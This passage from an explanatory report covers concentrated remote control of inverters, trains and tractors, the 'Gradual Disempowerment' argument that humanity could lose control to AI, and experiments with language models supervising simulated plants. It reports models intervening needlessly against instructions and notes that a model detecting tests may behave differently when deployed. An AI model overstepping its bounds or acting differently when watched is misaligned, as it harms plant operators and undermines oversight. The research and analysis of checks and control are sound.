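| SolarEdge (Israel) | 25 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| GoodWe (China) | 17 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Fronius (Austria) | 17 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

These figures are rough. Some of the inverters are in countries outside the continental grid, some are still in warehouses, and the cautious column is based on the false assumption that every company sells the same mix of rooftop and large systems. But the errors would have to be very large to bring Huawei's ratio below 1.

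A ratio above 1 doesn't mean a blackout would follow. In 2023 two French nuclear plants disconnected simultaneously, removing 2.66 GW from the grid, and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. DNV estimates that a sudden loss of 10 GW would probably start a cascade, but says a precise figure needs more research. On the cautious assumptions, only Huawei and Sungrow could cause a loss that large.

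The ratio also leaves out voltage. DNV's simulations suggest that switching many inverters at once between absorbing and supplying reactive power could trip protective equipment nearby. DNV has kept the detailed results confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

The 3 GW figure comes from experience with accidents. Luxembourg's energy regulator, ILR (2025), describes it as covering the worst combination of outages that grid operators expect. Those outages do not include a deliberate shutdown of one brand's equipment.

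### An argument in four premises

The argument that automation concentrates power runs as follows:

1. Networked sensors and actuators let someone command machines from a distance.
2. Economies of scale in data and software favour a few providers.
3. Users can't easily change provider or run their machines offline.
4. Nobody outside the provider can inspect its commands or veto them.

If all four premises hold, a few parties can direct essential functions or withhold them. Each premise can be partly true, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

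### Switching off inverters and tractors

In November 2024, some owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found that their solar systems had stopped working. The screens displayed a message that the devices were not approved for use in Pakistan, the United States or Britain, with a contact for each country. The BornCity blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* connects the shutdown to a dispute over sales rights. An American company, Sol-Ark, had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, but other firms had been selling them there.

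Deye gave a different explanation in heise online's *Photovoltaics*. It said that "a few inverters" in the United States had displayed a message, that it had not controlled them remotely, and that the devices regularly and automatically check their own authorisation. But BornCity also collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama, and a reader with a house in Costa Rica described 16 days without electricity or running water until Deye supplied a code. Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did.

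The accounts disagree about whether someone sent a command or the inverters followed a rule already stored in them. The difference affects the remedy, because an owner can block a command by disconnecting the inverter from the internet, but a stored rule may still run. It matters less for who had control, since Deye wrote the rule and held the code that restarted the machine. Nobody has published the number of inverters affected, so the case shows that a manufacturer can withhold electricity from individual homes, but not that it can threaten a grid.

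Remote disabling can also serve an owner's interests. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. But the same lock can disable any tractor with the same equipment, so farmers have to trust whoever controls it.

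Companies have good reasons not to abuse this power, since disabling customers' equipment invites lawsuits and drives away buyers. SolarPower Europe found no attack on solar equipment comparable to the worst attacks on other parts of the energy sector, and DNV's own tests had found no direct evidence of an intentional back door (a hidden way in) in any inverter. However, a company's good intentions don't help if someone steals its credentials. DNV scored each threat from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, then multiplied the three:

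| Threat | Impact | Ease | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer misuses its own access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Hackers take over a manufacturer's access | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Hackers exploit weak login systems | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |

All three scores count as "high" on DNV's scale, and DNV warns against reading much into differences within a category. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the danger comes as much from the account's size as from the company's nationality, because a trusted manufacturer with poor security could also lose control of 20 GW.

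### Why there are so few suppliers

The inverter market is concentrated. DNV found that 12 manufacturers, nine of them Chinese, accounted for 85% of worldwide shipments in 2023. China had about 80% of the world's capacity for making solar and battery inverters in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026).

The second premise is that concentration comes from data and software, but the IEA attributes China's low prices to a huge home market, automated factories and fierce price competition. Companies that compete fiercely on price aren't obviously a single centre of power, so the premise needs other support. Solarman's platform provides some, because one piece of software can serve many brands.

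A government could also make rival companies act as a single controller. The six largest Chinese manufacturers together shipped 219 GW of inverters to Europe, which is 73 times the design loss before allowing for darkness or missing connections. SolarPower Europe notes that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, but it also considers a conflict between Europe and China very unlikely. None of this is evidence that Beijing has used inverters against anyone. The 73-fold figure is best read as a worst case that depends on a political decision.

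### Leaving a supplier

A buyer who hasn't chosen an inverter can avoid a particular supplier quite cheaply. The IEA calculates that an inverter from a company based outside the EU's "high-risk" countries adds just under 2% to the cost of a large European solar project. For small systems, the premium is 3 to 4% with string inverters, the common type, which serve a row of panels, and about 20% with microinverters and hybrid models. European factories could make about 95 GW of inverters in 2025 and demand was around 90 GW, but they couldn't always make the models buyers wanted.

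Someone who already has the equipment is in a much worse position. Replacing a working inverter means paying for a second one and for an electrician, and manufacturers limit the warranties of inverters that aren't connected to the internet. DNV estimates that more than 90% of homes and small businesses leave theirs connected. Owners also can't always refuse an update. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that some Deye inverters stopped supplying electricity after an automatic update, which Deye delivered even to owners who had blocked a particular internet address to stop it.

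A modern tractor may need its maker's software to diagnose a fault or accept a new part, and John Deere gave the full version of its repair tool only to authorised dealers. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, and several states sued the company in January 2025. Deere called the suit baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because it doesn't carry them out directly.

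The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere must offer its diagnostic and repair tools to owners and independent workshops. Its dealers may not retaliate against people who use the tools. Deere must also pay five states $1 million for their costs and accept ten years of compliance checks. The order then went to a federal judge for approval. Farmers had reached a separate $99 million settlement with the company in April.

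Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, found that campaigners welcomed the FTC's deal but questioned why the government hadn't taken the case to trial. A trial could have produced a ruling that worried other manufacturers, whereas the settlement binds only Deere. The reported terms make it easier for a farmer to get a broken tractor repaired without a dealer, but they don't address who may lock a tractor remotely.

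The third premise is therefore strong for equipment people already own and weak for new purchases. Inverters and tractors last for many years, so a change in what people buy only slowly reduces the capacity an existing supplier can reach.

### The trains that would not start

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, supplied Impuls trains to a regional railway in Lower Silesia. In 2022 the railway sent several of them for a major overhaul at SPS, an independent workshop that had won the contract. SPS reassembled them according to the manual, but the trains would not move, and their computers showed no fault.

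SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists, who extracted the software and worked out what it did. They reported their findings in December 2023 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. Some trains carried code that disabled them if they stayed for about ten days at certain coordinates, which matched the locations of workshops run by Newag's competitors. Other trains had different triggers, including a date. The specialists also found a sequence of buttons in the driver's cab that unlocked the disabled trains.

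Newag denied putting any such code in its trains, suggested that others had tampered with the software, and sued SPS and the specialists. Dragon Sector's detailed account explains why trains failed at rival workshops, but a competitor of Newag had hired the group, and its published technical analysis is not a legal finding about who wrote the code.

None of this required a remote command. If Dragon Sector is right, whoever wrote the code exercised control over the trains years in advance, without the railway's knowledge. The ratio applies here too, with L as the number of trains the railway can spare. A railway with three spare trains can tolerate the loss of two, but if the same code stops six, R is 2 and some passengers have no train.

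The fourth premise is that nobody outside can inspect or veto. Dragon Sector inspected the software, which is the best evidence against a strict version of the premise. But the inspection took specialists months, on trains that had already broken down, and they ended up in court for it. Most buyers can't do this. SolarPower Europe notes that testing an inverter from outside is unlikely to reveal hidden code that hasn't yet been triggered. A full review of the source code could find it, but the manufacturer would have to hand over its intellectual property, and reviewers would have to repeat the review for every update.

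Even the hardware can be hard to check. In a 2025 Reuters report carried by TechCentral, two anonymous sources said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. DNV offers an innocent explanation for at least some such devices. Manufacturers often add a mobile connection to make support more reliable but document it poorly, and an attacker could still use that connection.

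Governments can veto what buyers can't inspect, and several have begun to.

### Restrictions on inverter suppliers

Lithuania acted before most of Europe when its parliament voted 79 to 1 on 12 November 2024 to stop Chinese companies from getting remote access to the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts. LRT (2024) reported more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that size, some of them with Chinese control systems. The ban applies to new plants from May 2025 and to existing ones from May 2026, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar wind storage devices* (2024). Owners may keep their Chinese inverters, but the manufacturer may no longer adjust them or switch them off remotely.

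The European Commission restricted funding instead. In April 2026 it told EU-funded projects to exclude inverters from high-risk suppliers, with a transition for grid-connected projects already in preparation, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). The restriction concerns China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China sells many inverters. China's commerce ministry objected in May. Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time, but the Commission kept its deadline of 1 November, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). For off-grid projects, the restriction starts in April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026).

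Broader legislation is still in progress. By the end of November, member states had reportedly dropped the idea of naming risky countries in a revised Cybersecurity Act. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) adds that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure.

These rules miss much of the problem. The IEA expects the funding restriction to apply directly only to large projects and to leave out most rooftop systems. But manufacturers have the most direct access to rooftop systems after installation, and usually have none to large plants. Lithuania's 100-kilowatt threshold has a similar gap, because a million home inverters can add up to 5 GW though each is far below the threshold.

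A better rule would limit the total capacity that one account can control, rather than the size of each plant. SolarPower Europe recommends a similar rule. Above a critical total, only parties in the EU or in countries with comparable legal protection could control small devices remotely, including through software updates. The European industry has a commercial interest in supporting this rule, which would still let two of its manufacturers, SMA and Fronius, control more capacity than the grid is built to lose. The controlling party's location determines which courts can punish misuse, but limiting the damage from a stolen password requires a cap on how much capacity an account can change or how quickly.

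Limiting how fast any one account can change output is a promising option. At no more than 50 megawatts a minute, an account would need an hour to remove 3 gigawatts, and grid operators could start other power stations in the meantime. Equipment outside the manufacturer's control would have to enforce the limit, or someone with stolen credentials could remove it. A limit on commands also wouldn't stop malicious code that DNV describes, which would act on a chosen date or when the grid reaches a certain state. Inverters that received such code over several months could all shut down in the same second.

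### What central control does well

Some of the same powers make equipment safer. A manufacturer can use one update to fix a security flaw in every inverter it has sold, while the owner of a rooftop system may never learn that the flaw exists. DNV often finds default passwords in solar plants of all sizes. Remote access would also have made Germany's 50.2 Hz problem much quicker to fix.

Dispersed control can also cause problems. In 2023, some solar owners in Romania used installers' passwords to switch off a function that reduced their output when the grid's voltage was too high. They earned more, but the utilities lost a means of protecting the network. Each household gained little and had little effect on the grid, so nobody had much reason to stop. A central controller could have coordinated the households, and a regulator would have known whom to hold responsible. Taking thousands of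 owners to court is much harder than suing one company, as the FTC did with Deere over the company's rules for repairs.

On 30 August 2022, in hot weather and after an unexpected outage at a power station, the utility Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 smart thermostats in Colorado for several hours and stopped residents from changing them. The residents had joined a voluntary programme in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. They could normally override the utility's settings, and Xcel told the Denver television station KMGH that this was the first time in the programme's six years that they couldn't. Some customers said their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

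By the measure used above, Xcel's power was modest. If each air conditioner drew 3 kilowatts, the thermostats controlled 66 megawatts. For a grid that can withstand losing a 600-megawatt power station, R is 0.11. The utility was also trying to prevent blackouts, which would have left many more people without any cooling.

A low ratio means little danger to the system, but someone who is ill in a house at 88°F could still be harmed, so the ratio can't settle whether the arrangement was fair. That depends on whether people understood what they had agreed to, whether they could leave, and whether the utility exempted those whom heat could seriously harm. The programme was voluntary, which is a real difference from the Deye and Newag cases, but people who had overridden the settings for six years could reasonably have believed that they would always be able to.

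Central control is easiest to defend when it is limited to a stated purpose and the people affected can find out who used it and why. For example, manufacturers need permission to install tested updates if they are to repair inverters faster, but they don't need permission to switch off a million inverters at noon. Manufacturers often combine both permissions because one unrestricted account is simpler to run.

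### Who senses the environment

Geographers use the name "Smart Earth" for the growing network of satellites, sensors and software that measures rivers, forests and oceans. These places have no single owner who could choose a different supplier. In *Smart Earth* (2018), Karen Bakker and Max Ritts reviewed more than 3,000 academic publications on the network and picked out five issues for environmental governance: data, real-time regulation, predictive management, open sourcing and citizen sensing.

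Real-time regulation comes closest to a control loop. An agency could, for example, close part of the sea to fishing as soon as tracking data show that protected animals have arrived, and reopen it when they leave. Whoever sets the threshold and runs the model then decides each day where people may work. Most environmental sensing gives no one this kind of power. A thousand microphones in a forest can be used to identify birds without controlling anything, so they don't concentrate control under the definition used here. Such monitoring can still influence decisions, because it is easy to leave a species or pollutant out of a rule if nobody measures it.

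In *Smart forests and data practices* (2020), the sociologist Jennifer Gabrys traces how digital practices in forests progress from observation and data collection to automation and regulation. She is partly concerned with whose understanding of a forest the system adopts. Software that optimises for stored carbon may recommend fast-growing trees, while people who live in the forest may value grazing, hunting or a burial ground that isn't in any dataset.

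Community sensing gives residents evidence of their own. In *Just good enough data* (2016), Jennifer Gabrys, Helen Pritchard and Benjamin Barratt describe their work with residents of north-eastern Pennsylvania worried about air pollution from gas extraction. The residents monitored the air near their homes and worked with the researchers to turn the readings into "data stories" that combined measurements with local knowledge. Readings from cheap monitors may not meet a regulator's standards, but they can be good enough to show where to look with better equipment.

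This helps counter the fourth premise, because it lets outsiders check what an agency or company claims about the air. It does little about the first three. A resident with an air monitor can prove that a compressor station is polluting the valley but cannot shut it down. Many cheap monitors also send their readings to the manufacturer's servers, which makes the community dependent on another distant company. Keeping a local copy of the data solves part of that problem at little cost.

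### Losing control to companies and losing control to AI

In every case discussed so far, people in an organisation held the power or were accused of holding it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the stronger claim that humanity as a whole, including the people who own AI systems, could lose control to those systems.

The argument starts with why economies, cultures and governments have served human needs as well as they have. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures need people to create ideas and pass them on. An employer who treats staff badly enough faces a strike, and a government that loses its officials can't carry out its orders.

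If AI systems can do this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes each organisation to use them, because a company that keeps people in its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. As institutions come to depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less to bargain with. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to write laws that favour them, and those laws speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden takeover or any AI system that seeks power.

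One reply is that people would keep legal ownership. Shareholders could live on the profits of automated companies, and voters could tax them to support everyone else. But property and voting rights depend on institutions that enforce them, and the argument is about what happens when those institutions no longer need the people who hold the rights. Governments do protect people who contribute little to the economy, such as the very old and the severely disabled, which suggests that law and moral conviction matter as well as bargaining power, although the people who insist on that protection have bargaining power themselves.

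Others answer that AI systems which faithfully serve their users would help people defend their interests. A farmer's AI adviser could read the repair contract and warn against signing it. But the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe arises even if each system does what its user wants. Fifty growers whose thermostats work as instructed can still overload a power line. People may learn from good advice that the collective result will be bad, yet individually have no reason to act differently. People do solve such problems with laws and agreements, so the reply would hold if AI made those easier to reach, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

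Power might also go to a small group of people rather than to AI. In that case, the right concern is the concentration of control described in the rest of this section, and breaking up large accounts would help more than measures aimed at AI itself. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the small group faces the same competition as everyone else and would also have to delegate its decisions to AI.

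The cases in this section can't settle whether people have already lost control of automated systems, but if anything they count against that idea. Deye's authorisation check and the code in the Polish trains were simple rules that people wrote, and at least Deye's had an easily understood commercial purpose. The remedies came from human institutions that still worked: a court case in Illinois, a vote in Vilnius, and three specialists with a laptop.

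Home inverters and Google's data-centre cooling illustrate one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that dependence builds up through individually sensible choices. Homeowners connect an inverter to keep its warranty, and Google's operators handed over cooling to save themselves work. Nobody in either case decided to give up control for good, and Google's operators could take it back. Evidence for the stronger claim would be an organisation whose managers wanted to reverse an automated decision and had the legal right to do so, but couldn't afford to because every competitor had automated as well.

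## Whether AI can do or support the supervisor's work

AI can take on a supervisor's work in three roles. As an adviser, it recommends what to do and the operator decides. As an actor, it changes setpoints or starts procedures itself, within bounds engineers have fixed. As a checker, it reviews commands from another controller, which may also be an AI system, before they reach the plant.

AI is attractive for this work because it doesn't lose concentration on a quiet night shift and can read hundreds of alarms in the time an operator needs for one. In the earlier example of a rising tank level, cutting diagnosis from five minutes to one would let the operator finish three minutes early instead of one minute late.

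The AI may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. It also adds another complicated system for someone to supervise. Bainbridge's argument applies to that person too, since the better the AI performs, the less practice they get.

### The Tennessee Eastman study

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested language models as actors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a shared test since 1993. Gas and liquid react in one vessel, other equipment separates the products, and unused gas returns to the reactor. The plant is unstable, so it needs constant control to keep running.

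The models worked above the ordinary control loops and could not move valves. At each decision they could change one of nine setpoints, start one of four prepared procedures, shut the plant down in an orderly way or do nothing. They could also switch on two advanced control functions. One keeps the mixture of reactants in balance, and the other cuts production when pressure nears its limit. Conventional control is called "full" when both functions are on from the start and "reduced" when both are off, as they sometimes are in real plants. Every model began from reduced control. A model made a decision when an alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run.

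A screening program first checked each action against fixed limits on the size and timing of changes. For changes to setpoints and control functions, it also copied the plant's state into a second simulation and ran it six hours ahead twice, once with the action and once without. It rejected actions that would cause or hasten a shutdown, or leave too small a margin in pressure or temperature.

Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios. Five needed no action, five led to a shutdown under reduced control, and three involved a new product grade that reduced control could not always reach. Each scenario ran with three random seeds, which varied the measurement noise, so every supervisor faced 39 runs. Alhazmi tested four model configurations as supervisors, namely Claude Sonnet-5 at high and low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For comparison, a scripted supervisor had the same information and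 permitted actions as the models but followed nine fixed rules.

| Supervisor | Runs kept going (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Final diagnosis right (of 39) | Average output (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced conventional control | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Sonnet-5, high effort (main model) | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
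| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

### What a perfect score hides

The main model saved all 15 runs that reduced control lost, with no training on this plant. Full conventional control and a set of nine simple rules also saved all 15. The models could succeed by switching on functions that engineers had already designed for such disturbances. The result suggests that a model can identify the right function to switch on when it has been left off. It gives little reason to add a model to a plant where those functions are already on, especially as full conventional control also made 12% more product than the main model.

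Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action. They did so despite instructions not to act on disturbances that would correct themselves, and despite having an accurate six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. The plant survived 39 of the 40 interventions, but an operator watching such a system would still have to work out each time whether the intervention was needed.

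Final diagnoses were right in 93 of 156 runs, or 60%. The main model's first diagnosis was right in only 10 of 39 runs, but its last was right in 26. In four of those 26, it had found the right cause earlier, dropped it and come back to it. The models' diagnoses were still far better than those of the scripted rules, which is the clearest sign that the models' reasoning added something. The plant's survival depended less on correct diagnosis than one might expect, because the two advanced functions work against many different faults.

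The way data were presented also affected the models' performance. In an early version of the test, Alhazmi gave the main model the target for product grade and the measured grade as separate numbers. In one scenario, the model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When the summary also stated the difference between the two numbers, the error fell to 0.2 points. The operators at Milford Haven had a similar problem because they had separate readings but no display that compared the flow in with the flow out.

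### Three shutdowns that passed the screen

Three of the models' 156 runs ended in a shutdown. Each time, the liquid level in the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product, went too high or too low. The screen had approved every action the models carried out.

In one run, Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed an imbalance in the reactants as a sticking valve. It made four changes to level setpoints before it switched on the function that corrects such an imbalance, and the stripper overfilled. In another, GLM-5.2 took five actions against a disturbance that needed none, and drained the stripper. In the last, GLM-5.2 found the right cause and responded correctly, but half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. The setpoint changes that followed overfilled the stripper.

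The screen checked each action separately and only six hours ahead, but these shutdowns came between 11 and 22 hours into the runs, after the effects of several actions had accumulated. Suppose a tank is holding steady at 60% full, and each of three changes makes the level fall by another 2 percentage points an hour. After the first change, the level would be 48% in six hours, so the screen approves it. Three hours later the level is 54%, and the screen approves a second change that would bring it to 30% in six hours. Three hours after that the level is 42%, and a third change would leave 6% in six hours. The screen approves that too, and the tank runs dry seven hours later.

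For the main model, the screen made no difference at all. When Alhazmi removed it, the model still kept all 39 runs going.

Alhazmi recommends checking whole sequences of actions, and handing control to a fallback or a person when the plant stops responding as predicted. Another proposal is a gate that blocks any intervention while the forecast looks acceptable. This would stop much of the needless activity, but it could also leave more of the work to operators. In a small pilot on four scenarios, the share of time that DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the plant without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to 41% under a cautious gate. A company that had installed the AI to relieve its operators would then need them more than half the time, often in the middle of a disturbance.

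### How far the results carry over

The models and the screen both used a simulator that knew the plant's exact state and the disturbance under way, which is information no real plant could provide. Alhazmi did this so that nobody could blame a failure on a bad forecast, but it probably makes the success rates too high. The scenarios also included no faulty sensors or valves, so the results don't show how the models or the screen would perform in a case like Taum Sauk.

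The study covered one simulated process and included no trial in a real plant. No human operators faced the same disturbances, so it doesn't show whether the models were better or worse than people. The sample was also small. Even if the 39 runs were independent, having no shutdowns would be consistent with a true shutdown rate of about 7%.

Stronger models released since then, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, may well diagnose faults better, but it is harder to guess whether they would show more restraint. With more reasoning effort, Sonnet-5 avoided a shutdown that it had caused with less, but it intervened needlessly in nine runs instead of seven. A better model also wouldn't extend the screen's time horizon.

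Trials of newer models may also be less informative, because a model that detects signs of testing may behave differently in live operation.

### Other experiments with plant faults

Language models do worst when they replace the basic control loop. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested whether a model could hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The model's average error was about a third larger than a conventional controller's, and each decision took 34 seconds on average. The temperatures kept changing during that time, so its decisions were often out of date. Some of the models tested also made simple physics mistakes, such as ignoring heat losses. The paper suggests that such systems might start as advisers.

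Language models are better suited to setting targets for a conventional controller, at least for some tasks. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. When the column had to reach a new target under unusual conditions, the model's error was at most about 36% of conventional predictive control's. When the column had to be held steady against disturbances, the model's error was about ten times that of predictive control. Rosenthal concludes that predictive control should remain the default and that a language model should be used only where someone would otherwise have to replan. This fits Alhazmi's finding that the models were too ready to act.

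Recovery from a known fault is a more promising task for AI. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested two small language models on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor. The better model succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing unit and 28 of 30 on the reactor, while the other succeeded in 51 and 23. But the researchers told the models where the fault was, which removed much of the difficulty. A simulation tested each plan before it took effect, and the model could try again if the plan failed. Retrying corrected small mistakes but didn't help when a model had misunderstood the problem. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, the weaker model failed in six of ten runs, and none of its retries helped. Operators most need help with new faults, but the simulation can test a plan only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

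*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, with 20 fault scenarios in a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without an AI agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With most combinations of model and checking method, between five and eight did. Much of the gain came from starting a spare pump when the main one failed. Because a simple rule could do that and the baseline plant had no supervisor, a comparison with Alhazmi's scripted supervisor would also have been useful. In four scenarios with a loss of cooling, no single permitted action could have kept the plant within safe limits.

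The agents sometimes made things worse. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and an agent lowered its target level, so the controller drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent.

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the AI was working, but a real plant would have kept running. When one of the pumps failed, the plant had just under seven minutes before it stopped. GPT-5 nano took about 8 seconds per decision without a check, while Mistral 7B with a simulated check took an average of 405 seconds, which would have used almost all of that time, even without counting the time needed to detect the fault. Some of this delay came from running models locally on a single graphics card, and faster hardware would reduce it.

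*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) presents several prototypes that connect language models to digital models of factory equipment. The prototypes automated much of the planning work, but Xia still finds human intervention necessary in safety-critical conditions. That finding agrees with the official advice to keep language models out of safety decisions.

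### Responding to an intruder

An attack on a control network also puts staff under time pressure, and staff at the Polish heating plant first mistook an attack for a contractor's error. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) used reinforcement learning, not a language model, to train an automatic defender on a replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers and two water tanks. The defender estimates how far an intruder has got from six counts of network traffic, and can then wait, reset a computer, reset a tank process or reset nearly everything.

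Against three types of attack, the best version performed almost as well as a defender that could see the attacker's progress directly. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that this version's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real attacker might behave differently, and the researchers haven't tested it on other networks or against other kinds of attack.

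A reset can also interrupt the process it is meant to protect. Le and Stadler penalize interruptions in training but have not yet included operational safety, such as whether a particular process can safely be restarted at that moment. Pogorelec suggests a more modest use of the same idea, a screen showing the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer. The system would then only advise, and an operator who knows the state of the tanks could choose when to reset the computers.

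### A checker that shares the controller's mistakes

The checks in these experiments raise the same problem as backup sensors. Suppose an AI supervisor proposes 10 harmful actions in every 1,000, and a checker misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful action gets through. But if a share c of the harmful proposals comes from an error that the checker also makes, the fraction it misses is

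c + (1 − c) × 0.1

With c = 0.5, that is 55%, so between five and six harmful actions get through.

A checker can also reject good proposals. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the other 990, it blocks about 50 acceptable actions to stop four or five harmful ones. On an ordinary day this may do little harm, but during a fault the checker could block the action that would have saved the plant.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared several checks. In one, a second call to the same language model judged the proposal. Others simulated the next 30 minutes or applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

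| Model | No check | Same model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding once per event | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Asking the same model to judge its own proposal worsened the results in two rows and helped slightly in one. The judge let through some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. The fixed rules did much better with Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, but they also required it to fill in a structured record, which may have guided it to a better answer. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be luck.

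The simulated check had an unrealistic advantage because it was an exact copy of the plant, whereas in practice the simulation will be wrong in places. If the AI supervisor uses the same simulation to choose its actions, as in the Tennessee Eastman study, it will choose some actions because of those errors, and the check will approve them for the same reason. The two computers at British air traffic control failed together in much the same way. A check based on different measurements and written by different people would be less likely to repeat the error.

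Even an effective check may contain a problem without fixing it. In six of ten runs of one of Rosenthal's tests, the language model stopped trying to meet the required purity. A simulated check kept the error from growing but left the column off target, whereas adding one line to the model's instructions stopped the behaviour. In a larger set of runs, 534 of the check's 590 interventions occurred because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so a person reading the log would have had trouble finding the interventions that mattered.

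Owners can test a checker with proposals they know to be bad. When Vyas and Mercangöz did this, their fixed rules blocked 12 of 20 bad proposals. A plant still needs an independent safety layer that can stop it regardless of what the AI proposes and the checker approves. Such a layer stayed active throughout their experiments.

### Advice to operators

Grid researchers mostly favour using AI as an adviser. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes assistants that recommend ways to relieve overloaded power lines in real time, helping operators without full automation. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes AI agents that carry out technical studies of the grid, with experts checking the results in critical cases. Such studies suit AI well because an engineer can examine them before anyone acts on them.

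The largest effort in this area is AI4REALNET (2026), a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs until March 2027, according to AIODP, a European platform for AI research. The project argues for AI assistants on the grounds that control rooms spread information over many screens and existing tools can be too slow for real-time decisions, while people remain accountable for the outcome. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the project has built a tool that shows operators AI recommendations with their context, and has extended simulators for all three industries. These tools make it possible to compare operators alone, AI alone and the two together, but they don't yet show which would do best.

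Research on other kinds of work is mixed. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one example, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right in about 88% of cases, so combining them could have helped a lot. But people couldn't tell when to trust the AI over their own judgment.

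There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, with recommendations from a conventional algorithm. When they also had a language model's advice, they did better than both people with only the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm, beating the stronger of the two by about 10%. People ordering stock have time to think, which people in a control room often lack.

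If a plant's owner is not willing to let the AI act alone, it may also make more sense to ask whether operators do better with the AI than without it, rather than whether the two together do better than either alone. By that standard, 69% is a clear improvement on 55%. The formaldehyde-plant experiment described earlier also suggests that AI support helps operators, though automation bias could cancel some of the benefit when the advice is wrong.

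Operators of slow plants may not need to choose yet between an AI that advises and one that acts. In the Tennessee Eastman study, the main model made 468 decisions in 39 two-day runs, or about six a day, and most were to do nothing. An operator could have reviewed every one, and an operator who had watched the stripper level fall for ten hours might have refused the next change. Approval is much less practical when a pump fails and the plant has seven minutes left. A tested rule that starts the spare pump is then faster than the operator or the language model, and much easier to check.

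## Override, manual fallback and the rules that require them

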